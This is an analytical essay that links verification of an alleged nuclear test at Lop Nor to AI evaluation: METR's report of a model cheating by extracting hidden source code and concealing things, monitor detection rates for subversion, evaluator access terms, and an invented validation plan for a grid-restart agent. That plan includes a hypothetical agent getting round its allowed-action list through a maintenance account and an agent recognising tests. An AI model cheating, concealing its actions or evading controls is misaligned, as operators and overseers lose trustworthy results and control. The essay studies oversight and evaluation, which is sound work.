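Ben Dando, head of seismology at NORSAR, the Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, found that the ratios between wave types fitted an explosion. But the signal was weak and only one station had recorded it, so Dando thought a natural event was still possible. In the Kara Sea case, data from the second station had established the location. A P/S ratio from a single station is also less reliable than an average over several.

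The possible size of the explosion depends heavily on how it was fired. Richards and Kim equate magnitude 3 with about 50 tons for an explosion in firm contact with the rock. If amplitude is proportional to yield, then

yield at magnitude 2.75 = 50 tons ÷ 10^0.25 = about 28 tons,

which agrees with Dando's estimate of perhaps tens of tons. Kitov cites a decoupling factor of 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities, which would raise the figure to between 140 and 280 tons. The factor of 70 from the American salt-dome test would raise it to about two kilotons. DiNanno had said that China was preparing for tests of hundreds of tons, so the recording is compatible with the accusation. It is just as compatible with a much smaller explosion that nobody tried to muffle.

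Even good evidence of an explosion would not show that it was nuclear. A chemical explosion usually produces about the same seismic signal as a nuclear explosion of twice its yield, so the 16.3-ton chemical explosion in Nevada in October 2023 would have looked like a nuclear explosion of about 33 tons, close to the estimate for Lop Nor. Nobody has cited radioactive gas or particles from Lop Nor in the public dispute.

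Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Washington think tank CSIS, looked for signs of a test by comparing satellite images of Lop Nor's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They found no significant change, but they point out that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in the same tunnel area without leaving signs visible to a satellite. The images therefore barely change the odds that a test took place.

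Kitov searched the seismic recordings again using waveform cross-correlation, which looks for matches between new recordings and those of past events. It can reveal signals about ten times weaker than standard processing finds. Using 76 past events as templates, Kitov found 30 possible events in the region between 21 and 23 June, 12 of them on the 22nd. Two thirds fell within the same nine hours of the day, so Kitov suspects that most came from mines and other industry. An automatic system produced the list and no analyst has reviewed it.

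The method works best when the new event was close to an old one, within several kilometres for nearby stations. Kitov's catalogue begins in 2003, seven years after China's last announced test, so the templates presumably include no nuclear explosion at Lop Nor. A secret test there might match none of them. Kitov does not identify any of the 30 as the alleged test, and the study neither confirms nor refutes it.

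The region's one catalogued event that day illustrates how little seismologists can learn from weak signals. It had a magnitude of about 4, and both Kitov and CSIS ruled it out as the alleged test. Although its amplitude was more than ten times that of the alleged test, one agency lists its depth as 10 km and another as zero, values that agencies often assume when they cannot calculate a depth.

China calls the accusation groundless and says the United States is inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the American claim seriously because secret intelligence may support it and Lop Nor has been busy for years. When NPR asked whether such intelligence existed, Yeaw declined to answer. Without such intelligence, outsiders can only consider how reliable earlier American accusations were, including those about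 the Kara Sea event and the inflated estimates of Soviet test yields. That history doesn't make the accusation false, but it is a reason to ask for the evidence.

"Cannot tell" is the right verdict on the public evidence, perhaps with a slight lean towards some kind of explosion. Better data might not end the argument, because the treaty, as Rodgers and Bermudez note, does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States holds that any self-sustaining chain reaction counts, but other governments have never formally agreed to this definition.

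### When an AI evaluator cannot tell

AI evaluators sometimes have to give the same verdict. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

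| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement and said the highest was well beyond the range where its tasks are reliable. A reader who saw only the standard figure would have mistaken it for an ordinary result with a wide margin of error.

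Although its measurement failed, METR still reached a conclusion on the most important question. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This was a sensible approach, but the evidence was not entirely independent because OpenAI had supplied the other scores.

METR also found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see. OpenAI's monitoring had caught it cheating and concealing things, so METR thought the monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The worry is reasonable, but by this reasoning neither more misbehaviour nor less would clearly be good news. METR says evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out which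 explanation is right.

An evaluation report should also separate what a model did from why it did it, much as seismologists distinguish an explosion from a nuclear explosion. In the 2026 incidents, the attacks by Claude models were on record, but Anthropic's first explanation of them was an inference, which the company later revised. Labeling the two separately allows evaluators to withdraw an explanation without casting doubt on the event.

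### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for every step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

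The CIA published the panel's conclusion about the Kara Sea event without the steps behind it. The verdict could have said that the event was not a nuclear test because it took place under the sea, a claim based on seismic arrival times, and because nobody had drilled there, a claim based on surveillance. A critic could then have said which step was weak.

Apollo Research is examining four claims about OpenAI's models that could form the outline of a safety case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them from OpenAI. In short, they are that training did not reward subversion (secretly working against the developer), that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

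These claims are not independent. The evidence that no model has attempted subversion is that OpenAI's monitors have not caught one, which means little unless the monitors can detect attempts. Suppose they catch each attempt with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that they miss all of n attempts is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If d is 90%, the monitors would miss both of two attempts only 1% of the time, so a clean record is good evidence that there was at most one. If d is 20%, they would miss all of 13 attempts about 5.5% of the time, so the same record is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 13. A safety case that reports "no attempts observed" should therefore also give d, just as the treaty organisation gives its 500 tonnes. d has to be estimated from staged attempts, and it would be lower for a model that hides its reasoning better than the models in those attempts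 did.

An honest safety case for a condition that has never been observed will probably contain at least one "cannot tell". The developer then needs an argument that does not depend on predicting the model's behaviour. For example, if nobody knows what a model would do with control over its own monitoring, the developer can rely on evidence that the model has no such control. Seismologists use depth in a similar way, since an event deeper than anyone can drill cannot be a nuclear test, whatever its signals look like.

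A developer also has to decide what to do when the verdict is "cannot tell". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. If a model can pass either review with a claim unresolved, the company is in practice treating "cannot tell" as "safe".

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

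A safety case is more convincing if someone outside the company has checked it. The contract terms published in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under similar restrictions. It reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information. It therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

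Both companies loosened their terms in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. A month later, OpenAI named four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements.

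| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six weeks, a handful of models and selected internal tests | Six people for four months, with agreed limits |
| What the company may withhold | Non-public information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
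| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted material | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. A delay may be justified while the company fixes a security hole. But a late report may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses.

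Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This reasonably protects against misunderstandings, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling. Transluce will study at least one such model, and a company may give a model access to important internal systems long before the public can use it. Transluce can report those findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but other researchers will not be able to check them.

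Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect this if they did. If Apollo's verdict is "cannot tell", Apollo should say whether the evidence was ambiguous or OpenAI withheld it, because more research might resolve ambiguity but only OpenAI can release what it withheld.

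Employee-like access does not guarantee a report that others can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that, except where noted, no redacted material had been important to its conclusions.

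The chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the redactions protected commercially sensitive information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report, while accepting "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The concern about helping competitors is plausible, and readers can at least see from METR's disclosure how much they are taking on trust. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion is most useful when evidence is ambiguous.

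Anthropic could get a second verdict without publishing anything sensitive by giving the same material to another evaluator, who would reach a conclusion before learning METR's. If the two disagreed, the public would know that the evidence was open to dispute. If they agreed, the conclusion would no longer depend on one team's reading, though both teams would still have seen only what Anthropic chose to show them.

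## A validation plan worked through for one AI system

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent to help operators restart the power grid of continental Europe after a total blackout. The agent and all its test results below are invented. That whole grid has never blacked out. The developer wants to know whether, during a restart, the agent would stay within its authorised actions and hand over to a person when unsure.

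Researchers are already working on simpler agents of this kind. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on 46 cases in each of two grids. In each case, the standard power-flow calculation finds no solution, and the agent has to repair the case with a limited set of actions. Unlike a mistake in a real restart, which could black out a city again, a mistake in these tests affects only a calculation.

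The closest real case is the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to about 55 million people in Spain, Portugal and part of France (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). The rest of Europe still had power, and a line from France was live again 11 minutes after the collapse, according to ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators. After a continental blackout, there might be no neighbouring grid with power.

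### Defining failure

Operators restart a dead grid in small sections, called islands, that run on their own. They begin with the few power stations that can start without outside electricity, a procedure called a black start. They then connect other stations and blocks of customers, and join the islands once they are stable.

In this example the agent may propose any step, but it may carry out only those on a list, such as energising named lines and connecting customers within one island. It must hand over if measurements disagree, if voltage or frequency leaves an agreed range, or if a step fails twice. A run counts as a failure if the agent

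- sends a command outside the list
- gets round a limit, for instance by splitting a large block of customers into several small ones
- carries on when it should have handed over.

The developer counts unnecessary handovers separately, because an agent that handed over everything would never fail.

This definition leaves out bad decisions within the agent's authority. Shortly before the Iberian collapse, power was swinging back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol, which included reconnecting ten lines in Spain and reducing exports to France. Bialek explains that this helped with the swings but raised the voltage, which then set off the collapse. An agent could pass every test below and still make that kind of mistake, so operators would need separate evidence that its proposals are good.

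### Measures and predictions

The control system's log of commands is the easiest measure to justify. The list of permitted actions is stored in software outside the model and does not depend on what caused the blackout, so a command not on the list is a breach in any blackout. The log would not show that the agent had talked a tired operator into a forbidden step, so the developer also has to check what the agent tells people.

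Separate software decides when the agent should have handed over. Its limits should rest on physics where possible. When operators connect customers to an island, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

f × P ÷ (2 × H × S),

where f is the normal frequency (50 Hz), P is the added demand in megawatts and S is the total rating of the running generators in megavolt-amperes (MVA). H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full rating.

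According to the Spanish government's report on the blackout, the first block of customers reconnected in Spain was 31 MW, with support from the French grid. If operators added the same block to an island with 500 MVA of generators and an H of 4 seconds, the frequency would start to fall by 0.39 Hz per second. Unless the generators responded, it would take under three seconds to reach 49 Hz, where Spain starts to disconnect customers automatically. With 30,000 MVA running, the rate would be under 0.01 Hz per second. A limit on the change in frequency should therefore suit both grids, whereas a limit in megawatts that suits one could be dangerous in the other.

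The developer might also fit a probe to the model's activations to detect uncertainty. There is no comparable reason to expect the probe to work in a new emergency, so its output should count only as an extra reason to hand over, never as a reason to continue.

Before the first test, the developer gives the grid operator a dated document listing its predictions and the results that would lead it to withhold or restrict the agent. In this example, the developer predicts that the agent will have no failures, make unnecessary handovers at fewer than 10% of steps, and hand over most often when telephone links fail. Without this document, the developer would be tempted to blame the first failure on the simulator.

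### Simulated restarts

Ordinary engineering software should calculate the voltages and frequencies, and a language model can play the people on the telephone, so that the model's mistakes are confined to what those people say.

The engineering software needs checking too. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) points out that common security assessments omit the voltages at which protective relays disconnect power plants. In the April 2025 cascade, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, causing their relays to disconnect them as well. A simulator that modelled the relays could still have been wrong if its builders had taken the settings from the grid rules. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, investigators found that some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

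### Partial restart drills

The developer could add the agent to partial drills that would take place anyway. In these drills, a crew separates a hydroelectric station and a stretch of line from the live grid, starts the station without outside power and connects a small load. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), from the Spanish regulator, notes that European rules already require regular tests of restart equipment and, at least every five years, a review of restart plans by simulation. The experts who investigated the blackout want realistic black-start tests every three years.

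At first, the agent would only propose steps while people ran the drill. The developer would simulate each drill beforehand, record what the agent did in the simulation, and compare that with what it proposed during the real drill. A difference would point to an error in the simulator.

Drills are easier than a real blackout. The trade magazine PAC World reports that Portugal requested black starts at two power stations within about ten minutes of the collapse. After failed attempts, they succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, waits of about three and a half hours and nearly five hours. Telephone systems also failed at power stations and local distribution companies. Drill organisers can imitate some of this by cutting the telephones or declaring that a station has failed to start, but the agent may still recognise a drill and behave differently. There will also be few drills, and eight without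 a failure would leave a 95% upper bound of 31% on the failure rate.

### Twelve sealed families

The developer asks engineers from several grid companies to write 20 families of scenarios, each built around a different kind of trouble, such as false voltage readings or contradictory orders from two control rooms. The developer uses eight families while building the agent and keeps the other 12 sealed until the end. Suppose the agent then goes through 25 runs of each sealed family, 300 in all, without failing.

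| What the developer wants to bound | Clean results | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per run, over the same mix of families | 300 runs | 1% |
| Failure rate per run within one family | 25 runs | 11% |
| Share of families that would produce failures | 12 families | 22% |

A new kind of blackout counts as a new family, so the 22% figure applies. The 1% figure applies only if the next restart comes from the same mix as the tests. Running each family ten times as often would cut the 1% to 0.1% but leave the 22% unchanged.

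The 22% is also a little generous, because 25 runs will not expose every bad family. If the agent failed 2% of the time in some family, it would still have a 60% chance of passing all 25 runs.

The figure also holds only if the families are independent, but they share a simulator and probably some of their authors' habits. A correlation of only 0.1 between families would make the 12 equivalent to about six independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 41%.

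More seriously, the calculation assumes that the next blackout will come from the same pool as the twelve families. The Iberian blackout would have broken that assumption for anyone sampling from past European blackouts. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first in continental Europe in which power plants disconnected one after another as the voltage rose. Existing defence plans mainly guarded against falling frequency. They disconnected customers as designed, which Bialek says tended to raise the voltage further. Twelve families based on earlier blackouts might easily have included no such event, and a clean score on them would not have shown how well the AI system would judge one.

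Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, fairly calls the blackout unprecedented, but its claim that the blackout was unforeseeable is doubtful. Power Magazine reports that investigators found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe. Engineers who write scenario families should therefore study smaller incidents as well as blackouts.

### An outlier test for the agent's proposals

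The developer next fits an outlier test to months of normal operation, during which the agent proposes routine switching. Everything about a restart would look unusual by comparison, so the developer has a conventional planning program propose a step from the same measurements and tests how far the agent's proposal differs from it.

Suppose the threshold flags 1% of routine steps. If that rate held during a restart, 400 steps would produce about four false alarms, which operators could easily check. The simulated restarts and drills would show whether the rate holds.

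The test cannot detect an error that the agent and the program share. If both had followed the protocol on the morning of the Iberian blackout, both would have proposed reconnecting lines, and the test would have flagged nothing.

### Replaying the Iberian restart

The Spanish government's log of the restart includes some real decisions on which to test the agent. At 14:34, for example, the link from Morocco tripped, and operators later had to restart the southern island. The developer can give the agent the situation just before the trip, then tell it the link is lost and see whether it hands over. Black starts also failed in six areas of Spain, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise them from neighbouring zones. A continental restart would rely much more heavily on black starts, so these failures are probably the most relevant part of the log.

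They still amount to only one blackout. Europe's previous comparable blackout was Italy's in 2003, on a grid with far less solar power.

The record is also incomplete. The public version of the government's report leaves out the names of power stations and many of their output figures. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that investigators had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies. The log contains only what people did, so once the agent chooses a different step, the simulator has to supply the consequences.

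A current model has probably read about the blackout in training, too. The developer can change the names and times, but the model may still recognize the blackout from the order of events. A failure in the replay would therefore be more informative than a success.

The developer can use the same record to check the scenario families. If the engineers wrote them after reading the official report, it would be no surprise that they include overvoltage and dead telephones. A fairer test would be to count how many of that day's problems appear in the restart scenarios that grid companies had on file before April 2025. A low count would be a reason to distrust the 22%.

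### Deploying, restricting or withholding

Suppose the score had not been clean, and in one of the 300 runs the control system blocked a command and the agent found a maintenance account that accepted it. The failure rate would be a third of a percent, with an upper bound of about 1.6%, but the developer should still withhold the agent. The safety argument assumed that the agent could not get around the list of permitted actions, and another thousand clean runs would not change the fact that it had. After fixing the fault, the developer would need new sealed families because it would have seen the old ones.

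A different result would justify narrowing the agent's authority. Suppose it never goes outside the list, but in 9 of the 25 runs in one family it carries on when it should have handed over. In that family, rooftop solar panels switch themselves back on and upset the balance of a small island. The problem is realistic, since renewable generation that operators could not control made it hard to keep islands stable in April 2025.

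The developer could bar the agent from islands with a lot of solar power, but operators had little information about small solar installations that day, so they might not know when the rule applied. A simpler restriction is to let the agent propose connecting customers and have a person connect them. *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026) describes a similar division of work for restoring grid sensors. In its system, a language model organises and explains the work, established software does the calculations, and operators can inspect the intermediate results.

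The evidence may also be inconclusive. Suppose the agent never fails, but its internal activity suggests that it took 280 of the 300 runs for simulations. The other 20 runs give an upper bound of 14% on its failure rate, even if they are independent. The developer should report that the tests could not settle whether the agent would behave as well in a real blackout, and say what might, such as runs built on measurements recorded in real drills. Until that is settled, the agent should have no power to switch anything.

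Withholding the agent does harm if it would have shortened a blackout. In Spain, only about half of demand was back by 22:30, ten hours after the collapse. But some of the worst delays came from power stations that would not start and telephones that failed, and an agent with switching rights could have fixed neither. It might have helped people plan faster, but it can do that by making proposals, without switching rights. Even if every validation result were clean, the case for letting it operate switches in a continental restart would be weak.

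### What the operator would receive

If every test came back clean, with no sign that the agent had treated them as tests, the evidence would support a statement like this one for the control room:

> **This agent is for proposals only, and a named operator must approve and carry out every switching step.** In 300 simulated restarts, covering 12 kinds of blackout kept out of its development, this version never exceeded its authority or missed a required handover. If your blackout is one of the 12 kinds on the attached list, you can expect such a failure in fewer than about one restart in nine. If it is not, our tests cannot rule out such failures in as many as one new kind of blackout in five, and the true figure could be higher if yours is unlike anything we tested. In that case, a second engineer should check each proposal against the measurements. We did not test whether the agent's proposals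 are the best ones. Operators should stop using the agent if it continues after a handover condition. This statement lapses when anyone changes the model, its tools or its list of permitted actions.
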